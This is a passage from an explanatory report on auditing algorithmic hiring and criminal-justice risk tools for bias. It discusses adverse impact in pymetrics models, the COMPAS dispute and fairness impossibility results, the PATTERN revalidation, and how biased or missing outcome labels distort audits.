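| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

After correction, the team found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants at six positions and against White applicants at four. They also found it against women at 17 positions and against men at one.

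The 10.62% refers to the positions tested, not to all 1,746. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's own summary, reports that 26% of Black "applicants" applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is about 31%.

The 11,513 missing recommendations for Black applicants amount to 29 for every 100 applications they sent to these positions. This figure probably overstates the typical gap somewhat, because positions where chance widened the gap were more likely to meet both conditions.

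The 82 positions received an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 166 at the other tested positions. This helps explain how about a tenth of positions could receive a quarter of Black applications. The difference may also reflect statistical power, since a gap is easier to detect where more people apply. Some positions with fewer applicants could have similar gaps that the test missed.

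Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, so the 60% whose race is missing did not necessarily decline to give it. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and could not test positions with too few answers. This is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people or employers with missing data differ from the rest.

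pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### False alarms from many tests

When an audit tests hundreds of positions, some will show a gap by chance. If no position had a real gap, the z-test would still flag a gap against Black applicants at about 2.5% of positions if they were compared with one other group. With three other groups of equal size, the figure would rise to about 6%, because the auditor compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Across 772 positions, chance alone would therefore produce roughly 20 to 50 false alarms. The team found 136 gaps before correction, so chance cannot explain them all, but it could explain a sizeable minority.

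The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that it flags. It works with p-values, each of which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. For *m* tests and a limit of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
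3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flag that result and all those before it.

If the p-values for five jobs are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the corrected limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. An auditor using these limits would flag the first three jobs, while one using the ordinary limit of 0.05 for every job would flag the first four.

If the method's assumptions hold, about four of the 82 positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants are false alarms. The correction addresses the objection well, but it misses some real gaps and does not identify which positions are false alarms.

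Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. Whether they do depends on how it chooses. A regulator who scans 772 positions and picks the worst needs to correct for multiple tests, or should at least check whether the gap persists among later applicants. The correction is unnecessary for a rejected applicant who tests only the job they applied for, because they have run a single test.

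### Race and sex together

Under the EEOC's guidance, employers compare selection rates between men and women and between racial groups, but they don't have to compare subgroups such as Black women and White men. The stated reason is that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. This is an assumption about how selection procedures behave, and it need not hold. If an employer has 100 applicants in each subgroup and selects 80% of White women and Black men but 60% of Black women and White men, both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 70%, but the impact ratio for Black women is 0.75.

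In the pymetrics records, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their subgroup, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. These figures do not show that combining race and sex uncovered a separate problem. Each subgroup's selection rate is compared with the highest rate among eight main subgroups instead of four racial groups, which lowers the ratio even if nothing else changes. The subgroups are also smaller and include only people who stated both race and sex. The team concluded that the disparities were similar to those for race alone.

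### The earlier audit of how the models were built

Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020 and were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to stated limitations. The company paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

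The audit examined how pymetrics built its models. The company trained each model to distinguish a client's successful employees from other players, then checked that the model's impact ratios were at least 0.8 on a reference group of past players. The auditors read the code and examined seven completed model-building files, one of them with its full data. They found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model through the process by corrupting the training data, as a dishonest client might, but failed.

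The auditors found that a data scientist could upload an untested model, because the production system did not repeat the check. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

A model can pass this test and still have adverse impact in use. The reference group typically contained more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group, and these players may have played differently from the people who apply for a particular job. An auditor who queries a model with invented applicants faces the same problem. The model that the auditors studied most closely passed the four-fifths test at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the result does not cover an employer that accepts only the top tenth.

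pymetrics told the auditors that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors did not examine that retesting, and they could not vouch for models customised for particular clients. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Bommasani and colleagues, but an employer that took "passed the audit" to mean that its own model had no adverse impact could have been wrong.

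### Rejected by every employer

Selection rates for separate jobs do not show whether the same people are rejected each time. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, 16% of people who apply to both will be rejected twice. If they use the same model and cut-off, 40% will be rejected twice, although neither employer's selection rates have changed.

Bommasani and colleagues measured this by comparing the share of people rejected everywhere they applied with an independence baseline. For someone who applied to *k* positions with rejection rates *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>k</sub>*, the baseline probability of being rejected by all of them is

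$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 20 people. But the observed rate exceeded the team's more exact baseline at every number of applications, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

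The pattern arises partly because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for applications within 330 days, so one day's bad results counted in every application during that period. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Most of the pattern therefore comes from different models that give high scores to similar ways of playing.

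Some of the overlap in rejections could also reflect real differences between applicants. If certain people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, careful employers will tend to reject the same people even if they don't share a vendor. The team compared the pymetrics data with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections closely matched the independence baseline. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those researchers designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree.

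To see whether any applicants were rejected by every model, the team had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In the records, 84% of people applied only once, so few came close to either number through pymetrics alone.

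### Cause and justification

The pymetrics models produced the gaps in recommendations, because the recommendations are their output. But the study cannot show whether the models made hiring less equal than it would otherwise have been, because it did not observe how the same employers would have screened the same applicants without them. Recruiters reading CVs might have produced smaller or larger gaps. The study therefore does not establish the Stanford HAI summary's claim that the tools "increase racial bias".

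Selection rates also don't show what causes a gap. Each model was trained on data from at least 50 of the client's current employees, so models trained on mostly White workforces may have favoured ways of playing that are more common among White applicants. Another possibility is that applicants for certain jobs differed in ways the games measure. An auditor would need the training data or an experiment to distinguish the two.

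Selection rates alone do not show whether the gaps are justified. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of how well the games predict performance, so they could not tell whether a model with adverse impact selected better workers, or whether another model could have done so with a smaller gap. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has adverse impact must produce such evidence. The procedure remains lawful despite the gap if it passes the validation requirements.

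An impact ratio close to 1 does not rule out bias either. An employer that selects 50% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 1. But if 50% of the White applicants and 70% of the Black applicants are qualified, the employer could be hiring every qualified White applicant while rejecting two in seven qualified Black applicants.

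## Comparing error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't measure what people do after the decision. Where an agency records that, as courts and prisons do with new arrests, an auditor can test whether errors differ between groups. One measure is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged. Another is the predictive value, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. In 2016, analysts applied these two measures to the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about bias.

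### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its vendor, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Courts elsewhere have used it in sentencing, which led to *State v. Loomis*.

The news organisation ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

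ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a flag. It gives these counts for the 6,150 Black and White defendants in its two-year sample, from which the other rows follow:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
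| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share rearrested among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Share rearrested among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same thing in both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants were rearrested. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS has it. COMPAS also roughly meets a stricter standard, calibration, which compares the groups' rearrest rates at each score from 1 to 10 instead of combining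 all flagged scores.

Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than White defendants with the same label. If arrests track offending equally well in both groups, the labels slightly understated Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants', which is the opposite of what ProPublica concluded.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. This is weaker evidence than the table because age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, but the regression sorted people into only three age bands. If Black defendants were younger than White defendants within a band, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

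### Why both calculations can be right

The four quantities in the dispute are mathematically related. Suppose a tool scores *n* people, of whom a share *p* (the base rate) are later rearrested. FPR and FNR are the tool's false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is its positive predictive value.

1. The tool correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) people.
2. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so the number it flags wrongly is *np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
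3. Dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

The result is Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both:

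| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (so that 60% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep the predictive value at 0.6, but only by failing to flag 74% of the people in that group who are rearrested. A tool could instead have a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. Flagged people would then have a 78% chance of rearrest in the first group and a 60% chance in the second, and Northpointe's objection would apply.

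Calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool makes no false positives, so that both groups' false positive rates are zero. Neither condition held in Broward County.

The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of a gap the base rates account for. If COMPAS had kept its White predictive value and false negative rate but faced the Black base rate, the false positive rate would have been 38%. That covers 15 of the 21 points between White and Black defendants. Most of the remainder arises because COMPAS caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, at the price of flagging more people wrongly. (This split depends on which quantities one holds fixed, so it's an illustration and not an estimate of cause.)

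### The same conflict without a threshold

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a similar conflict remains when an audit drops the flag and judges the scores themselves. As Chouldechova summarises their result, a score cannot in general meet three conditions at once: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who do not reoffend, and the same average score in both groups among people who do.

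The proof is short when scores are probabilities. If 30% of the people scored at 30% reoffend, and so on for every score, then a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *a* be the average score of the group's non-reoffenders and *b* that of its reoffenders. Then

$$p = (1-p)\,a + p\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the right-hand side is 0/0 and puts no limit on *p*. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool never errs. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the tool is nearly perfect.

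The lender's model is perfectly calibrated for the 100 borrowers in the opening example, but it gives the two groups different average predicted risks even among people with the same outcome. Among borrowers who repaid, the average is 15% in group A and 30% in group B. Among those who defaulted, it is 40% in group A and 55% in group B.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

The impossibility results do not establish which test to prefer. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of bias because they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the tool treats people.

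Even when two groups have the same base rate, a perfectly calibrated tool that applies one threshold to everyone can produce different false positive rates. Suppose the tool flags anyone with a risk above 50%. In one group everybody has a 30% risk, so the tool flags nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In another, half the people have a 55% risk and half have a 5% risk. The base rate is again 30%, but the tool flags half the group and the false positive rate is 32%.

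A group's false positive rate can also change because the mix of people being assessed changes. In the lender's group B, 12 of the 30 people who repaid were flagged, or 40%. Suppose 50 more people from group B apply, each with a 10% risk of default. The lender flags none of them, and 45 repay. The false positive rate drops to 12/75, or 16%, although the lender treats the original 50 exactly as before. Similarly, a police force could lower a risk tool's false positive rate for the group with the worse rate by arresting more low-risk people from that group.

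This argument refutes ProPublica's inference, because a gap in false positive rates does not show that a tool treats equally risky people differently. But false positives still harm the people wrongly flagged, and calibration does not remove that harm. Chouldechova considers a policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, if a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve on average 2.6 months more than White defendants who were not rearrested.

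Whether a false positive is a burden depends on what the score is for. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help. A person wrongly flagged by such a score may benefit, and the false negative rate matters more because it is the share of people needing help who were missed.

The burden argument also does not determine which remedy to use. An agency could give the groups different cut-offs, but it would then detain some people and release others at the same estimated risk because of their race, which US law is likely to treat as disparate treatment. It could also lighten the penalty for being flagged or predict more accurately to reduce the number of errors, and it could do either without deciding which fairness measure is correct.

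Calibration also has a serious weakness. Suppose the lender stops distinguishing between people in group B and gives all 50 a predicted risk of 40%. Twenty of them default, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But if the lender refuses everyone above 30%, it now refuses the whole group, including the 20 people whom the fuller model put at 10%. An auditor who checks only calibration would pass this lender. One who also checks the false positive rate would find that it is 100% and have a reason to investigate.

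### PATTERN and people with the same score

PATTERN, a US prison risk tool, fails in a way that the impossibility results do not make unavoidable. The First Step Act of 2018 required the federal government to score prisoners on their risk of reoffending and to review the tool every year. PATTERN scores each prisoner on two scales, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending, with separate versions for men and women. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit towards early release for each 30 days of approved programmes. Those who score minimum or low on both scales can earn five more.

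The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The reviewers calculated each person's score from old records and checked whether the person was rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. The tool, PATTERN, ranked people fairly well, with an AUC between 0.745 and 0.776 on its four scales. The reviewers then used regression to compare people of different races who had the same score.

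The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's chance of reoffending and that of White people with the same score. A negative figure means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to White people. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| | Men, any | Women, any | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
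| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

The general scales overpredict for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, but the scale for violence underpredicts for Black men. These errors do not cancel out, because a Black man whom the general scale wrongly puts at medium risk loses the extra credit whatever his result on the violence scale. The estimate for Asian women is large, but it is based on only 96 people, so it is weak evidence by itself.

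The same review gives unusually good evidence for the argument about the spread of risk. On the men's general scale, the false positive rate was 41% for both Black and Native American men, compared with 19% for White men. Yet PATTERN overpredicts for Black men and underpredicts for Native American men. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would have concluded that the two groups had the same problem. The reviewers gave priority to comparing people with the same score, citing Goel and colleagues' view that a gap in false positive rates is often better evidence about the people being scored than about bias in the tool.

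They also cite the impossibility results, which explain why PATTERN cannot satisfy every test when base rates differ, but not why it fails this one. A score can mean the same thing in both groups even with base rates of 50% for Black men and 43% for White men. The difference in base rates also accounts for little of the gap in false positive rates. By the calculation used for COMPAS, it would raise the White rate from 19% to only 25%, compared with a Black rate of 41%.

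Auditors can miss this kind of failure by testing categories that are too broad. The review's counts for men on the general scale give these three-year reoffending rates:

| PATTERN category | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% |
| Low | 32% | 30% |
| Minimum and low combined | 26% | 28% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% |
| High | 80% | 76% |

Black men reoffended less often than White men in all four of PATTERN's risk categories, but slightly more often in the combined group that qualifies for extra credit. The reversal occurs because nearly a third of the White men in that group were minimum risk, compared with a tenth of the Black men. A test on the combined group would have suggested that PATTERN was slightly lenient to Black men.

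The government has already changed PATTERN's cut-offs, which reduced the racial gap in how people are categorized. Changing the cut-offs cannot make the same score indicate the same risk for every race. Separate weights for each race could, but they would again treat people differently by race. Agencies have been more willing to treat men and women differently. PATTERN has separate scales for women, which address a problem ProPublica found in Broward County, where the same COMPAS category indicated different risks for men and women. Of those with a high score, 47.5% of women were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it.

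The overprediction for Black men and women was worse than in the previous year's review. It is unclear whether it has continued to worsen, because the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, had nothing newer on PATTERN's predictions than August 2024 when last checked in January 2026. The next review was due to include the first people released after PATTERN came into use. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also tests the tool, but it is not an independent check because two of the three researchers were the government's consultants on the 2024 review.

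### How long to follow people

A flagged person whom police arrest after 18 months is a false positive in a one-year audit and a correct prediction in a two-year audit. False positive rates therefore fall as the follow-up gets longer, and they need not fall equally. The PATTERN review's counts allow the same men to be assessed over three periods, with medium and high scores as the flag:

| | One year | Two years | Three years |
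|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, White / Black | 27% / 29% | 37% / 42% | 43% / 50% |
| False positive rate, White / Black | 27% / 49% | 22% / 44% | 19% / 41% |
| Predictive value, White / Black | 49% / 41% | 64% / 57% | 72% / 66% |

After one year, Black men's false positive rate is 22 points higher, and the impossibility results explain little of that gap because the base rates are almost equal. After three years, a defender of the tool could point to a larger difference in base rates and a smaller one in predictive value. The developers built PATTERN to predict three-year outcomes, so three years is the fairest test. A shorter audit is still useful as a warning, since an agency that waits three years will have used the tool on many people by then.

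Follow-up can also determine whether an audit finds any gap. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 Black and White defendants in ProPublica's data from their first release. They used survival analysis, which tracks day by day the share of people not yet rearrested. This keeps people in the analysis when their follow-up ends early, for example because they return to jail for breaking a probation rule, without counting them as successes.

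Each time someone was rearrested, the team compared that person's race with the racial mix of people still at liberty in the same risk category. If race made no difference, White defendants' share of rearrests would on average match their share of that mix. The team added up the deviations over time. Checking every day of follow-up gave them many chances to find a gap by luck, so they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a deviation chance alone would produce.

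Among defendants with a low COMPAS score, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often than White defendants. The gap became statistically detectable 270 days after release, but it may have begun earlier, since a small gap takes time to distinguish from chance. At its widest, it was 6.5 percentage points. The gap remained among people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, so it does not have the same explanation as the reversal in PATTERN's combined category.

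ProPublica's own table already contained a gap of this kind, 35% against 29% among people not flagged. The new analysis shows that detecting it depends on the length of follow-up. An auditor would have reported no detectable difference after six months but a clear one after two years.

Han and colleagues found no significant gap in the medium and high categories. This is limited evidence of equality, because only 396 White defendants had high scores, compared with 2,362 who had low ones. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may explain the gap among low scorers, and they acknowledge that differences in policing could too. Their data cannot separate these explanations or rule out that COMPAS omits something about the defendants that a better questionnaire would have captured.

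The rule for who stays in the sample also matters. An auditor measuring two-year outcomes has to leave out everyone assessed less than two years before the records end, including people already rearrested. If the auditor drops only those with no new arrest, the sample contains too many reoffenders, which inflates the base rate and the predictive value. The false positive and false negative rates are affected much less, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year samples, which many later studies of algorithmic fairness reused.

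### Where to set the threshold

Critics of ProPublica objected that a medium score should not count as a flag. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The difference shrank from 21 points to 11, but the ratio grew from about two to three. The change is similar for PATTERN. If only a high score counts, the three-year false positive rates for Black and White men are 15% and 6%, so the difference falls from 22 points to 8 while the ratio rises slightly. A vendor who quotes the difference at the strict cut-off and a critic who quotes the ratio can therefore both be accurate.

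Chouldechova found unequal error rates in COMPAS across the whole range of cut-offs, so a different cut-off could not have reversed ProPublica's finding, though it could easily reverse the finding for another tool. The most defensible threshold for an audit is the one at which the deployer's treatment of people changes. For PATTERN, that is the line between low and medium, where prisoners lose the extra credit. In Broward County, judges saw the score but made their own decisions, so no single cut-off describes what happened to defendants. The 45% and 23% are error rates for ProPublica's interpretation of the labels, not for the judges' decisions to detain.

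## Outcome records that are biased or missing

Error rates and calibration depend on outcome labels, which can be faulty in two ways that collecting more records of the same kind won't fix. The first is label bias, where the record measures the wrong thing. An arrest reflects what the police did as well as what the person did, and a performance rating depends partly on the manager who gives it. The second is the selective labels problem, where outcomes exist only for people who got the favourable decision. An auditor can't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or a rejected borrower would have defaulted. Managers' ratings also exist only for people the employer hired, so an employer that tests a screening model against them has both problems.

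### Calibrated to arrests, wrong about crime

Suppose two groups have 900 people each, and 40% of each group (360 people) commit an offence within two years. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in group 1 and 75% of those in group 2, whose neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. They arrest nobody who is innocent. The recorded base rates are therefore 20% and 30%. A developer fits a model to the arrests that gives each person a predicted risk of 10% or 40%, and the agency flags everyone at 40%.

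| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Arrested among the flagged | 120 (40%) | 240 (40%) |
| Arrested among the rest | 60 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Offended among the flagged | 240 (80%) | 320 (53%) |
| Offended among the rest | 120 (20%) | 40 (13%) |
| False positive rate, using arrests | 25% | 57% |
| False positive rate, using offences | 11% | 52% |

The groups offend equally often, and a flag is much less likely to be right in group 2. But an auditor with only the arrest records would find perfect calibration, and could attribute the gap in false positive rates to the difference in base rates for arrest. If police arrest a share *d* of a group's offenders, whatever their score, then a predicted arrest risk of *s* means an offending risk of *s*/*d*. The auditor needs *d* for each group, which arrest records do not contain.

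The gap between the real values of *d* depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that the limited evidence suggests differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests for violence, but they are for drugs. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance that police learn of a crime also varies with the offender's sex and age. Comparisons between men and women therefore have the same weakness.

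Label bias can make a tool look better than it is. The general scale of PATTERN, a US prison tool, overpredicts rearrest for Black men. If police are more likely to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the scale overpredicts their offending by more than it overpredicts their rearrest.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the audit with an outcome that depends less on the decision-maker who may be biased. Arrests for violence are probably a better measure than all arrests, but they are rarer, so the auditor needs data on more people. Courts record missed hearings without any help from the police. Using convictions removes some mistaken arrests, but every case still has to reach the police first. An employer could replace managers' ratings with sales figures, though these too may be unfair if managers give their favourites the best customers. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025)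 describes the same problem in medical records, which miss illness among patients who have trouble getting care.

### How much hidden offending would change the result

When no better outcome record exists, an auditor can ask how biased the label would have to be to overturn the finding. Fogliato and colleagues do this for COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the 2016 dispute. They assume that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants but miss some by White defendants. This is literally unrealistic, but the analysis depends on the extra share of White reoffenders who escape arrest, compared with Black reoffenders.

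ProPublica recorded new arrests for 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants. If the true reoffending rates were equal, about 295 of the 2,454 White defendants must have reoffended without being arrested. How counting them as reoffenders would change the error rates depends on whether COMPAS had flagged them.

| | White, as recorded | White, hidden reoffenders all unflagged | White, flagged as often as those arrested | White, hidden reoffenders all flagged | Black, as recorded |
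|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Predictive value | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

The error rates do not become equal in any of these cases. In the middle case, which seems the most natural, the gap in false positive rates grows from 21 points to 29. COMPAS also fails its vendor's preferred test in that case, because a flag is correct much more often for White defendants. Nobody knows whether the groups offend equally, but if they do, unequal base rates cannot justify the gap.

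A few unrecorded reoffenders can change the result of a calibration test. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS passes a standard calibration test on arrests, but would fail if 20 White defendants had reoffended without being arrested. This is the worst case, in which all 20 had a score of 8, where the recorded gap was already largest. If at most 10% of the White reoffenders at any score were not arrested, it would take 30 for COMPAS to fail.

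The same method can also cast doubt on a finding of bias. A model that the team fitted to Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overstate the risk of White offenders. That result would disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, again assuming that they were the ones whose missing arrests affect the result most. Correcting for the apparent bias would raise Black offenders' scores relative to White offenders', so an agency should first have some reason to think that the arrest data are accurate.

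### Policing and risk factors

Heavy policing also affects a risk tool's inputs. Many tools count earlier arrests, convictions and pending charges, and people in heavily policed areas collect more of these whether or not they are dangerous. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a numerical example with ten yes-or-no risk factors. In both groups, 3% of people will commit a violent offence, and the tool flags 62.4% of those people. Among everyone else, each risk factor is present in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed group. As a result, the false positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group.

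Out of every 10,000 people in each group, 300 will be violent, and the tool flags 187 of them. It also flags about 107 harmless people in the lightly policed group and 1,436 in the other. Its predictive value is therefore 187/294, or 64%, in the first group and 187/1,623, or about 11%, in the second. An agency that detained everyone the tool flagged would detain 1.6 people for each violent offence prevented in the first group and about nine in the second.

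Pollanen chose these inputs to isolate one mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The example assumes that heavier policing adds nothing to the records of violent people. If it instead raises the share of violent people with each factor from 68% to 75%, the sixfold difference in predictive value becomes roughly fivefold. A bigger reservation is that real tools cannot achieve the 64% predictive value. In the lightly policed group, the tool in the example is 57 times as likely to flag a violent person as a harmless one, while Pollanen puts current tools at two to six times. At 4.3 times, the figure for COMPAS, a 3% base rate gives a predictive value of only 12% before any difference in policing. When violence is rare, the main problem with existing tools is therefore that most flags are wrong in every group, and unequal policing makes this worse for some groups.

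In Broward County, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. These figures are consistent with the mechanism, but also with a real difference in past offending.

### Does COMPAS amplify the bias?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) claim that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models like COMPAS worsen the bias in their data. They compared Black defendants with everyone else in ProPublica's data using three methods. One weights people so that the two groups have the same mix of characteristics, another matches similar people, and the third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores within each. Black defendants' scores, which reflect predicted risk rather than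 recorded reoffending, were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method.

All three methods can adjust only for characteristics in the data. The article says that it controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in its appendix include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, and legal and custody status, and not earlier arrests or the current charge. Suppose a tool ignores race and adds one point for each earlier arrest. Two single men of the same age are in jail awaiting trial. One is Black and has four earlier arrests, and the other is white and has two. The analysis treats them as alike, so it attributes the two-point difference to race. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score, so adjusting for it could hide part of a real gap.

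Adjusting for earlier arrests would not fully solve the problem either, because if police arrest Black people more readily, the adjustment removes some of the unfairness the auditor is looking for. It would be better to report the gap with and without the adjustment, since the two figures measure different things. ProPublica did adjust for earlier crimes and still found higher scores for Black defendants, so some gap may well remain. But the 12% to 19% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of race itself.

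The evidence for amplification is weaker. COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk about 2.1 times as often as everyone else. Its formula is secret, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained their own logistic regression on the data, and it rated Black defendants high risk 2.7 times as often as everyone else. They infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much as their regression does. But they trained it to predict COMPAS scores, not arrests, so the comparison cannot show how COMPAS affected any bias in arrest records.

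A model can also widen a gap between groups by turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are truly high risk, and the model has no information about anyone beyond their group. If it picks the more likely answer for each person, it labels everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second, even though the labels it learned from were perfect. Its predicted probabilities are still 60% and 40%, which match the data. An auditor who suspects that a model amplifies a gap should therefore compare the groups' average predicted probabilities as well as the shares labeled high risk.

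Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that measuring accuracy against arrests exaggerates what society loses by using a fairer model. This holds wherever arrests are a biased measure of crime, and it does not depend on their estimates.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

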